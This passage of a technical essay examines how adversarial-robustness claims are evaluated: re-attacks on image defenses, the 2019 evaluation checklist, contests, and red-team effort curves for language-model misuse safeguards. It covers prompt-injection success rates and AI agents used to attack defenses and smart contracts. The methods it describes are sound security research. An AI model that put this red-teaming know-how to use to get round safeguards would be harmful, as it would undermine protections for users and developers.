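Carlini then broke four successive releases of the code, each with a one-line change.

| Release | What was wrong with the attack | Change | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA replaced a usable gradient with a poor estimate | Remove BPDA | 0% |
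| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient pointing away from adversarial examples | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third | A different rounding step made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the search | 0% |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The designers acknowledged the first break. They had not supplied a CIFAR-10 model for the second break, so Carlini had to train one himself, and they replied that the fix was incomplete for that dataset. For the fourth break, he sent them saved adversarial examples, which they did not verify. The second release still had 79% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits because it turned every pixel black or white. Earlier researchers had reported 87% for that technique alone.

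Sabre's designers first said that rounding was a necessary part of the defense and that they had left it out of the first release by mistake. They later said that the fourth release, which has no rounding, matched their original experiments. An assessor who relies on a published figure therefore needs to know which version of the code produced it.

The two sides also used "adaptive" differently. Sabre's designers claimed robustness against adaptive attacks, by which they meant picking the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically for Sabre outside the paper's scope.

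### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, which appeared in August 2024, reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. That November, outside researchers (Zhang and colleagues) published an attack on it. They trained the defense with its public code, and their AutoAttack results matched the figures in the code repository. Their corrected attack lowered accuracy to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.8% on CIFAR-100.

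The bug in the first version of that attack let the changes add up over successive rounds. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured them at 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after the first four rounds. With the default of 20 rounds, they could in principle have reached 160. Fort was right to reject the near-zero accuracy that Zhang and colleagues had reported, but the corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness.

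The corrected figure is well supported because two teams attacked the defense separately before combining their results in the new version. The APGD-based attack by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein left accuracy at 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. With only 100 test images for each dataset, the difference between the teams' results could easily be chance.

A stronger version of the defense remains in dispute. Fort attacked an ensemble built on all 54 layers of its network, kept the changes within 8/255, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues could not test the designers' strongest models because the designers had not released them. Both results can be correct, since they concern different models, but nobody outside the design team has checked the higher one.

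Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If a change alters what people see, it makes little sense to call the model's answer wrong. But two images and a limited choice of answers are weak evidence that this happens often, and the designers' original claim used the standard ℓ∞ budget.

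### Why the figures differ

An assessor can't tell what caused a drop in measured robustness from its size alone. Some attacks stop too early, while the attack in the first test of Sabre followed a bad gradient. Lee and Kim's experiment isolates one cause unusually well because they kept PGD and changed only how it computed the gradient. When attackers change the loss, the number of steps and the gradient together, an assessor can see that the original figure was too high but not which mistake mattered most.

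Programming errors can raise or lower a robustness figure, and people tend to look harder for them when a result disappoints. A designer will probably recheck the code if a defense scores 5%, but may not if it scores 90%. Attackers are similarly tempted to skip the check when accuracy drops to zero. One of the defense's designers found the bug in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

None of the three cases proves that anyone stopped testing because the numbers looked good. Measured accuracy fell in almost all the AutoAttack pairs, but that doesn't prove it either, because a flawed attack usually leaves measured accuracy too high whatever the designers' motives.

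Published figures can be too high even when everyone tests honestly. Suppose 100 teams each build a defense that doesn't work, and their tests expose 80 of them. Those 80 teams give up or start again, and the other 20 publish. Every published figure is then wrong, even though the tests were right 80% of the time. Carlini observes that a claim of near-perfect robustness is more tempting to accept than a marginal improvement, so reviewers may make the problem worse.

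### What independence adds

An outsider who repeats the designers' test mainly checks that they ran it as described. When Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", they only reproduced the designers' inflated figure. They learned something new by searching for adversarial examples on a modified copy of the model. Lee and Kim also measured DiffPure's robust accuracy as 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under their own PGD attack, even though both attacks used the improved gradients.

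Outsiders often lack resources that a defense's designers have. Carlini had no official CIFAR-10 model of Sabre at first. Compute can also be an obstacle. Li and colleagues ran 200 attack steps on DiffPure with 20 random draws per step, and each draw passes through about 100 denoising steps. Each image therefore needs roughly 400,000 evaluations of the diffusion network, plus the gradient computation. An outsider without enough compute for this may report a robustness figure that is too high and appear to confirm the original claim.

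Researchers who test someone else's defense may also have a stake in the result. Lee and Kim, and Li and colleagues, each reported a lower score for DiffPure in a paper that also proposed an improved purifier, so a low score for DiffPure made their own work look better. Their measurements of DiffPure agree closely, which is reassuring, but their figures for their own purifiers need the same scrutiny as any designer's figures.

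Designers can get some of the benefit of an outside test by trying to show that their own attack is too weak. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes such checks for purifiers that clean web-shop pages. Continuing the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages, with one extra APGD run, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second had clearly stopped too early. With a perturbation budget of 128/255, enough to turn almost any page gray, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. Unless guessing would be that accurate, the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

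### Ranking the sources

The table runs from the weakest source of a robustness figure to the strongest.

| Source of the figure | Evidence for its place |
|---|---|
| Designers running fixed attacks | In the AutoAttack pairs, mostly of this kind, 57 of 58 figures fell and 20 fell by more than ten points |
| Designers running an extensive or adaptive search | Qin and colleagues' figure held to within 0.03 points, but DiffPure's was about 25 points too high |
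| Outsiders running a standard suite | AutoAttack exposed many inflated figures and came within 0.7 points of a certificate, but left 62% on "Ensemble everything everywhere" |
| One outside team running an adaptive attack | Carlini reduced Sabre to 0%, but the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" broke its own budget |
| Several outside teams running adaptive attacks | Two teams came within three points of each other on "Ensemble everything everywhere", and two came within about one point on DiffPure |

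The middle of this order depends on the defense. For an ordinary deterministic classifier, an outside AutoAttack run usually deserves more weight than the designers' own adaptive attack. For a randomized purifier, a careful attack by the designers, with exact gradients and convergence checks, can deserve more weight than an outside AutoAttack run.

The top place is based on the fewest cases. Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence when they use the same method. Both outside measurements of DiffPure used PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random draws, the kind of averaging that Wang and colleagues say makes attacks on purifiers ineffective. DiffPure's true robust accuracy could therefore be well below 46% even under the original threat model. The two attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" shared some techniques, but separate teams developed the attacks using different search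 methods and losses, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

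## Evaluation checklists as evidence

The robustness figures that designers report for their own defenses range from nearly exact to completely wrong, and an assessor rarely has the resources to repeat the experiments and find out which. Checking how the designers ran their tests takes less work. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for this, intended for readers and reviewers as well as designers.

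### The 2019 checklist

The checklist's items fall into three rough groups: severe flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation, common pitfalls, and pitfalls that matter for only a few defenses. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken defenses whose flaws the designers would have found by following that item. The table arranges the main items by purpose.

| Purpose | What designers should do | Error this can catch |
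|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Give the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits | A claim that nobody can test, or that depends on secrecy |
| Attack adaptively | Attack the complete defense with a loss that suits it | An attack that fails for reasons unrelated to robustness |
| Check convergence | Double the number of steps and compare the results | A search that stopped too early |
| Vary the budget | Raise the budget until the attack always succeeds | A bug, or an attack that gets stuck |
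| Try other kinds of attack | Run a gradient-free attack, a label-only attack and a transferred attack | Gradient masking |
| Control randomness | Attack with the randomness fixed, then average over many draws | An attack that follows noise |
| Remove components | Attack a similar model without the defense | An obstacle to the attack that the designers never meant as protection |
| Release code and models | Publish the versions used in the paper | Mistakes that readers cannot see in the text |

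The convergence item doesn't set a number of steps because the number needed varies widely. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 small steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computation is a poor reason for stopping early.

When an attack fails against a defense that draws new random numbers for each image, the randomness may be protecting the model or the attack may be faulty. The attack's designers can check by making the defense use the same random numbers every time. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, they can gradually restore the randomness and see how the success rate changes.

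Releasing code helps outsiders most. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as they spent attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warn that following the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known in 2019, did not. New kinds of defense also need new items. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, added steps for defenses that adapt at test time. None of the defenses they tested was much better than an ordinary fixed model, and some weakened the model they were supposed to protect.

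### Why the thirteen self-evaluations failed

The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 are a useful test of the checklist's most important item, the adaptive attack. Almost all the designers had tried one. Three papers had no explicit adaptive analysis, although the code for one of these defenses included a BPDA-style approximate gradient.

It is an imperfect test of the whole checklist, because at least one of the thirteen papers appeared in 2018, before the list existed, and Tramèr and colleagues did not score the papers item by item. They did describe the mistakes in each evaluation, which fall into several types.

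In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier chooses a label and a separate detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. An attacker must get a wrong label and fool the detector for that same label. The designers' attack used a poor loss. It first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier called an altered cat a dog while the truck detector had the highest score, the attack would use up its budget on the truck detector, and the dog detector could still reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time and attacked both the classifier and the detector for that class.

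An evaluation that attacks only one component of a defense can overstate the defense's robustness. One defense based on the Fourier transform compresses each image before classifying it, to remove changes to a few pixels. Its designers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that compression repaired them. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 pixels can be enough to make a person read a different digit. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together, the median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended model.

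The evaluation of one detector used a needlessly complex attack. The detector checks whether adding noise to an image changes the prediction, and it counts how many attack steps are needed to change the label. A normal image should withstand the noise but need only a few attack steps to change its label. The designers tried to evade both checks with a loss that added four terms together, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any attack could optimize all four at once. They instead made an altered image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

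ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. The original evaluation tried to account for this randomness by restarting the attack several times, but each step still followed the gradient from a single random deletion. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletions at every step lowered accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. Accuracy fell from 50% to 32% for a version combined with adversarial training, which alone gives more than 40% with the same type of network.

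An ensemble defense based on error-correcting codes was published with a plot of accuracy against the attack budget, the most that an attack may change each pixel. At a budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, enough to turn any image gray, the model still had nearly 40% accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing, so the plot showed that the attack was failing. The designers instead took it as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. A numerically unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials was corrupting the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed it, changed the loss and repeated the attack from several starting points, which lowered accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to below 5%.

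Designers can run a recommended test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In other cases, a reader with the checklist could have seen the problem in the published results.

| Defense | Warning sign in the paper | Relevant item |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | No gradient-free attack on the defended model and no curve of accuracy against budget | Other attacks; varying the budget |
| A classifier built on a generative model | Accuracy above zero on digits at a budget of 0.5 | Varying the budget |
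| A detector for altered speech | An attack with no budget sometimes failed | Varying the budget |
| Diverse ensemble | Three nearly identical attacks with ten steps each | Other attacks; convergence |
| Mixup Inference | The adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the defense | Adaptive attack |

Such signs are easier to recognize after someone has broken the defense, and two of the thirteen evaluations had no obvious sign. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear red flags in the paper on one detector, partly because it gave few results. The designers of asymmetrical adversarial training seemed to them to have done everything right. A reader could find the fault in that evaluation only by working out whether a higher loss would bring the attacker closer to success.

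### How often researchers follow the guidance

Researchers adopted the adaptive-attack recommendation quickly. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These estimates are based on the defenses selected for successive re-attack studies, so they are only a rough guide to the whole field.

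Code release is harder to measure. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of published defenses, started with 1,652 papers that a language model had identified as possibly about defending against adversarial examples. It kept 211, or 13%, after removing papers without public code. But it also removed papers that did not describe a defense or whose defense was too similar to another, so far more than 13% of the real defense papers may have had public code.

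In a broader count, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. One pitfall, found in 20% of the papers, is learning spurious correlations. For example, a program for detecting network attacks may learn to recognize the addresses that the attacks in its training data came from, and then miss the same attack from a different address. Another pitfall is choosing a detection threshold on the test data, which inflates the final score.

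*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists all ten pitfalls. Most would matter even if nobody attacked the system, and only one, an inappropriate threat model, directly concerns an adversary. The count therefore shows that basic mistakes get past reviewers at good conferences, but it doesn't measure how often designers of robustness defenses follow the 2019 checklist.

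Arp and colleagues also ran experiments in four areas of security and showed that individual pitfalls can make performance look unrealistically good, which is evidence that following the rules matters. However, none of these studies compares how well defenses later withstood attacks depending on whether their designers followed the guidance.

A simple comparison of survival rates could also mislead. Releasing code and trained models makes a defense much easier to attack, so outsiders may break it sooner than an equally weak defense with no public code, leaving the more transparent team with the worse record. A fair study would have to score many papers for compliance, then give the same attackers the same amount of time with each defense, including any they first had to rebuild.

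### Process evidence and product evidence

Safety engineers have long debated a similar problem. Process evidence describes how people did the work, such as a record that two engineers reviewed every change to a program. Product evidence comes from the finished system, such as the number of failures in a test. Some software safety standards prescribe stricter working methods for more critical systems, partly because no practical amount of testing can demonstrate a very low failure rate. Critics reply that a program can fail often even if its developers followed every prescribed step.

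A robustness evaluation contains both product and process evidence. A defended model's 52% accuracy under an attack is product evidence. A record that doubling the number of attack steps made no difference is process evidence. It gives an assessor reason to think that a longer run of the same attack would not lower the accuracy much, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy or show whether the attack used the wrong loss.

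An assessor can't treat compliance as a measure of robustness without knowing how often defenses with a good compliance record turn out to be robust, which the missing survival study would have to establish. Until such a study exists, each completed item is best treated as an answer to a specific doubt. Adding up the items into a score, such as 17 out of 20, makes little sense because one serious mistake in the attack can invalidate the result even if the designers completed every other item.

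People who write assurance cases seem to use checklists in a similarly limited way. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners from their own professional networks. Nine had used checklists to assess confidence, mostly to look for gaps or to make sure that the case covered certain topics. Twelve had used defeaters, and all 19 relied on some form of review. One practitioner recalled that their organization had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time its staff deliberately looked for reasons to doubt the argument, they found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, roughly half of them difficult to fix. This is only one recollection, but it fits the experience with adversarial defenses, where completing the expected steps often left serious faults undiscovered.

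### Two compliance statements

Suppose two teams each submit a defense that adds random noise to an image before classifying it. Both report 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first team's compliance statement contains only a tick beside "adaptive attack performed".

The second team describes its attack, which runs PGD through the complete defense with a margin loss and averages each gradient over 40 random draws. The team also includes curves showing that the loss stops rising after about 60 of the 100 steps, and lists the other attacks it tried.

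| Second team's test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| One random draw per step | 71% |
| 10 draws | 56% |
| 40 draws | 52% |
| 80 draws | 52% |
| 40 draws and twice as many steps | 52% |
| Noise fixed during the attack and the test | 1% |
| Gradient-free attack | 74% |
| Attack transferred from a model without noise | 66% |

The assessor can now rule out several explanations for the 52%. More steps and more draws made no difference, so the search probably did not stop too early or follow a noisy gradient. The attack nearly always succeeded with the noise fixed, so it probably has no serious bug. The loss curves alone would have been weaker evidence, because the loss also stops rising when an attack gets stuck.

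The failed attempts are also useful. They show which other approaches the team tried, and an outsider can check whether each one had a fair chance of working. Here the failure of the gradient-free attack is weak evidence of robustness, since such attacks often do badly against randomness. Unlike the first team's tick, the list of attempts also lets the assessor see what to ask for next, because the team used only one loss and never tried a label-only attack.

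A tick is also easy to obtain for a weak defense. Suppose there are 100 robust defenses and 100 breakable ones, and the designers of 95 of the robust ones and 90 of the breakable ones could truthfully tick the box. The tick would then hardly help to tell the two groups apart. If 60 of the robust defenses but only 20 of the breakable ones could produce a record like the second team's, that record would be three times as common among robust defenses. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the record should distinguish the groups better than the tick does because many faulty attacks would fail at least one of the tests.

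Even a detailed description of an attack should come with code. The main text of the Mixup Inference paper described an adaptive attack that averaged several finished adversarial examples, while the appendix described one that averaged gradients at each step. Tramèr and colleagues found from the code that the designers had used the first method, which is much weaker because averaging the results of several failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. The speech detector's designers had not released their attack code, so Tramèr and colleagues could only guess why that attack had failed.

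Tramèr and colleagues point out that even papers that break defenses usually show only the final, successful attack and leave out the failed attempts. They suspect this is one reason designers copy an attack that worked on an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to their own defense.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of checklists worry that designers will do the minimum needed to tick each box, and that reviewers will accept the ticks without looking closer. The worry is reasonable, since reviewers accepted the paper on Sabre, the filter that Carlini broke four times, even though its designers had never built an attack specifically against it.

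But the checklist also let Carlini identify many of the gaps just by reading the paper. The designers had tried several nearly identical attacks, but no gradient-free attack, label-only attack or random noise, and they had not tested the model with parts of the defense removed. They also understated the accuracy of earlier work, reporting about 30% for adversarial training on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3, when the correct figure is around 90%. This made Sabre's improvement look much larger than it was.

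Some of these checks take very little expertise. Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, the checklist and a screenshot from the paper, and asked for one sign that the evaluation might be flawed. It identified both of the paper's impossible results, the high accuracy on images that could have been solid gray and the speech model that did better under attack. But he had told it which figure or paragraph to look at, so the exercise doesn't show that it could have reviewed the paper alone.

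Readers could not have spotted other omissions from the text alone. The Sabre paper compares its defense with ME-Net, which works in a similar way, but doesn't mention that ME-Net had been broken. Sabre's designers told Carlini in correspondence that they had known about the break, yet they had not tried a similar attack on Sabre.

A checklist therefore helps by making omissions visible, but only if somebody looks for them and interprets them correctly. An empty box is a reason to doubt the evaluation, but it does not prove that the defense is weak, as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues shows. Carlini and colleagues suggest that designers who deliberately depart from the most important items should justify the decision. An assessor can go further and ask for a result or a reason beside every item, rather than accept a tick alone.

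## Contests, red teams and AI agents as attackers

A well-documented evaluation shows what a defense's designers tried, but an outsider may try something else or try for longer. Contests, bounties and red teams (groups that attack a system with its owner's permission) let an assessor judge the strength of the evidence by the attackers' effort, measured in people, hours, queries, prize money or computation. "No break in 2,000 hours" is stronger evidence than "no break" if the attackers spent those hours on attacks that could have worked.

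### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an open contest with no perturbation budget. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attacker gets the code and the weights and may submit any image that at least three human reviewers agree clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. One confident wrong answer breaks the defense. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the rules require it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

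Under Brown and colleagues' plan, a review board would choose promising defenses every few weeks and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first defense to remain unbroken for 90 days after being chosen would win half of the total prize pool. They had not yet set the amounts. A team could also fund the prize for breaking its own defense and get the money back if nobody succeeded.

The contest began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to the pixels, and the third, called spatial, rotated and shifted the image. Its project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these accuracy scores, among others, for models allowed to abstain on 20% of the images.

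| Model | Submitted | SPSA | Boundary attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 92.2% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues wrote a "defense" in a few lines of code that adds noise to the image and rounds the model's output to 0 or 1. It completely stopped both small-change attacks without solving the underlying problem.

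The prize phase apparently never opened. According to a copy of the project page in the software catalog Ecosyste.ms, in April 2020 the organizers were checking the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The catalog lists no code changes between September 2020 and July 2024. The contest is therefore not a sound example of a prize that attackers failed to win.

### What an unclaimed prize would show

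Even when a contest offers a prize, an assessor needs to know how much work people put into winning it. Suppose each hour of skilled work has the same small chance of producing a break. After 300 hours without one, we can say with 95% confidence that the average time to a break is more than 100 hours, because e^(−300/100) is about 0.05. After three hours without one, we can say only that the average is more than one hour. The number of people who signed up is a poor substitute for the number of hours. If 300 people each spend ten minutes on a defense, they put in 50 hours in total, and many of them probably try the same idea.

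The size of a prize limits how much effort people will put into winning it. A specialist who values their time at $100 an hour and expects a 50% chance of winning $1,000 has a financial reason to enter only if the attack should take less than five hours. An unclaimed prize of that size therefore mostly suggests that nobody saw a quick way to break the defense, and it is little evidence of how the defense would hold up against a patient attacker. This is only a rough guide, because some people attack defenses for the reputation or out of curiosity.

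The rules can also discourage good attackers or limit what they may do. Researchers connected with the bird-or-bicycle contest could submit attacks but could not win prizes. They included Carlini, who took part in all four of the re-attack studies described earlier. In another contest, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, attackers could query a model at most 1,000 times per image, a fifth of what Square Attack uses in AutoAttack. Doing well there is therefore evidence of robustness only against attackers limited to few queries.

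Some contests aren't designed to measure how long a system withstands attack. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a $500,000 competition to find new kinds of vulnerability in two of OpenAI's language models. The competition can produce a useful list of flaws, but an assessor can't tell from the prize pool how long the models would withstand someone looking for any flaw, old or new.

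### How success grows with effort

Testers of language-model safeguards often report how attackers' success rate rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers tried to make the model obey a third party's hidden instructions. The last column shows what the success rate would have been if every attempt had the same independent chance of success as the first.

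| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

A report that gave only the first row would make the model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker. But the simple prediction greatly overestimates the attacker's success at 100 attempts, perhaps because some targets are much harder than others or because later attempts repeat earlier failures. An assessor therefore can't work out the success rate after many attempts from the rate after a few, or the reverse.

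Developers also measure effort differently, which makes their results hard to compare. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic published attack success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts for the same model, while OpenAI reported resistance in another form.

Attackers who can learn from their failures gain even more from persistence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, language models attacked other language models in 21 scenarios and could change their approach after each response. They succeeded in 0–1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds, so a one-round test would have made all the defenders look almost equally safe.

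### Red-team effort curves

Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's safeguards with thousands of hours of red teaming. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues that results from large exercises like this are hard to connect to decisions about whether to release a model. It proposes recording a curve for each red-teamer instead of a single total.

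In their scheme, experts write a set of harmful requests representing what a malicious user would need. Each red-teamer tries to get the protected model to fulfill as many as possible, in any order. The developer scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Plotting requests fulfilled against hours spent gives that red-teamer's effort curve.

The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards that are easier to test separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts when the system catches them, because otherwise they would spend much of the test opening new ones. The developer instead adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A second red team measures how long it takes to replace an account. If that takes five hours and the system would have banned someone twice, the developer adds ten hours to that person's curve.

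Finally, the developer combines the curves into a distribution of requests fulfilled for any given amount of time and extrapolates it beyond the hours tested. Clymer and colleagues do not prescribe a formula for this. They prefer continuous testing because the extrapolation is so difficult, and recommend cautious methods if the developer tests only occasionally.

The difficulty comes mainly from sudden discoveries. Suppose a red-teamer succeeds on two of 50 requests in the first 100 hours. Extrapolating in a straight line gives four successes after 200 hours. But if the red-teamer finds a method at hour 150 that works on every request, the remaining 48 may take only a few more hours. The first 100 hours would have given the developer no sign of this, so a smooth trend line fitted to them would badly understate the risk.

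To turn effort into risk, Clymer and colleagues compare the model with and without safeguards. Let r be the number of requests a person has completed, Q the number they can use per day, and E(r) the extra time they need to get past the safeguards. If p(t) is the chance that their plan succeeds after t days, then

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Suppose someone needs 30 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes ten days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the person's chance of success on day 30 is what it would otherwise have been on day 10. If 60% of such people would persist for ten days but only 15% for 30, the safeguards stop three-quarters of those who would otherwise have got all 30 answers. The full model averages p(t) over the time that people are willing to spend, then multiplies by the expected number of attempts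 and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk from people who would succeed without the AI system.

A red team that is bored or has a conflict of interest can make weak safeguards look strong. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that contractors earn a bonus for successful attacks, own no shares in the developer, and be replaced if they do much worse than their peers. Their argument covers only novices with less than $30,000, so even a perfect set of curves would provide little evidence about a well-funded expert. They also call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

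### When every system is eventually broken

Suppose a red team breaks every system it tests, but needs ten hours for last year's release and 40 for this year's. Both results equally refute a claim that no allowed attack succeeds. But the extra hours could be the evidence an assessor needs if the claim is only that attacks take too much effort for most people to attempt.

One break per system is too few to show that the newer one is harder to break. If both releases were equally hard to break and the chance of success stayed constant from hour to hour, the second would still take at least four times as long to break as the first in one comparison out of five. The team may also have changed or learned from the first test. A fair comparison would use several separate teams, with half of them starting on the older system. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the developer should record "more than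 40 hours", because recording 40 would understate the time needed to break the system.

A small red team's results also overestimate how long a system will last in public. If a break takes one attacker 40 hours on average, 1,000 attackers working independently would find the first break after an average of 2.4 minutes of work each. Real attackers duplicate each other's ideas, so the first break would take longer, but the time still shrinks as more people join.

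Once one attacker publishes a working method, the next may need almost no effort. A company that runs its model on its own servers can respond by changing the safeguards or restricting access. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a method appeared that defeated all the safeguards, so a response within one month came in time. The parameters were only illustrative, and an attack that needs a few days would leave much less time. If an image classifier runs on devices its developers cannot update, they cannot respond in these ways, so a longer time to the first break helps them less.

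### AutoAdvExBench

Skilled attackers are scarce, which is one reason outsiders have never attacked so many of the published defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents, language models that can run programs and act on the results, could attack defenses instead. Carlini and four colleagues searched almost all of 612,495 papers from ten years and narrowed them to the 211 defense papers with public code mentioned earlier. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 simplified versions of published defenses from a self-study course.

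The agent receives the defense's code, a working version of the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It may also get the paper, though this did not help in early experiments. It must return altered versions of the images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the original images.

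This threshold is easy to check automatically, but it does not depend on what the designers claimed. In the AutoAttack results given earlier, the model from Mądry and colleagues kept just over half of its original accuracy, and the one from Atzmon and colleagues kept just under half. By the benchmark's rule, only the attack on the second model would count as a success, although the two models are almost equally robust. A "success" therefore does not always disprove the published figure. Carlini and colleagues add that they may have tested some defenses in simplified versions or with poor settings.

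The final 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports these success rates.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses | Real defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A developer who tested an agent only on tidy exercises would have learned little about how well it could attack research code.

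An earlier version of the study, from March 2025, shows where the best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. The agent had to complete four steps on each of the 51 real defenses.

| Step | Defenses on which the agent completed it |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model in a usable form | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full PGD attack | 11 |

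Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the library does not have. These defenses survived because of their age, so an assessor should give them no credit for surviving.

Nobody knows how many of the real defenses an ideal attacker could push below the threshold, so the 37% result doesn't show that the other 63% are robust, or that the ensemble missed 63% of breakable defenses. If an ideal attacker could break 80% of the real defenses, the ensemble missed more than half of the breakable ones, and if the share is 50%, it missed about a quarter.

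Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark with 2026 models. The logs in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so 37% is probably too low for today's best agents. Some of the improvement in any future run could come from memorization, because newer models may have been trained on published attacks on the same defenses. Memorization hardly mattered in 2025, since even giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably raise its success rate.

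### What survival means when attacks are cheap

The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in model fees. At the higher price, attacking 1,000 defenses would cost less than $4,000, although getting old code to run could cost far more. A team could therefore run the same agent on every defense from a conference, including those that no outsider has attacked, and report all the results.

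Similar searches already pay for themselves in another field. Anthropic reports that GPT-5 searched 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money, for $3,476, or about $1.22 each. It found two previously unknown flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in a simulation. The profit was tiny and GPT-5 found no exploit for nearly all the contracts, but the test shows that attackers no longer need a particular reason to look at a system. If a defense has lasted because nobody bothered to attack it, its developers can't count on that for much longer.

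*Claudini* (2026) proposes that testing against new attacks developed by AI agents should become the minimum standard for evaluating defenses. Passing such a test shows only that one agent failed to break the defense, and the 2025 results suggest that agents often fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. As in the planted-example test, the designer should first check that the agent can break a deliberately weakened version of the defense in the same code.

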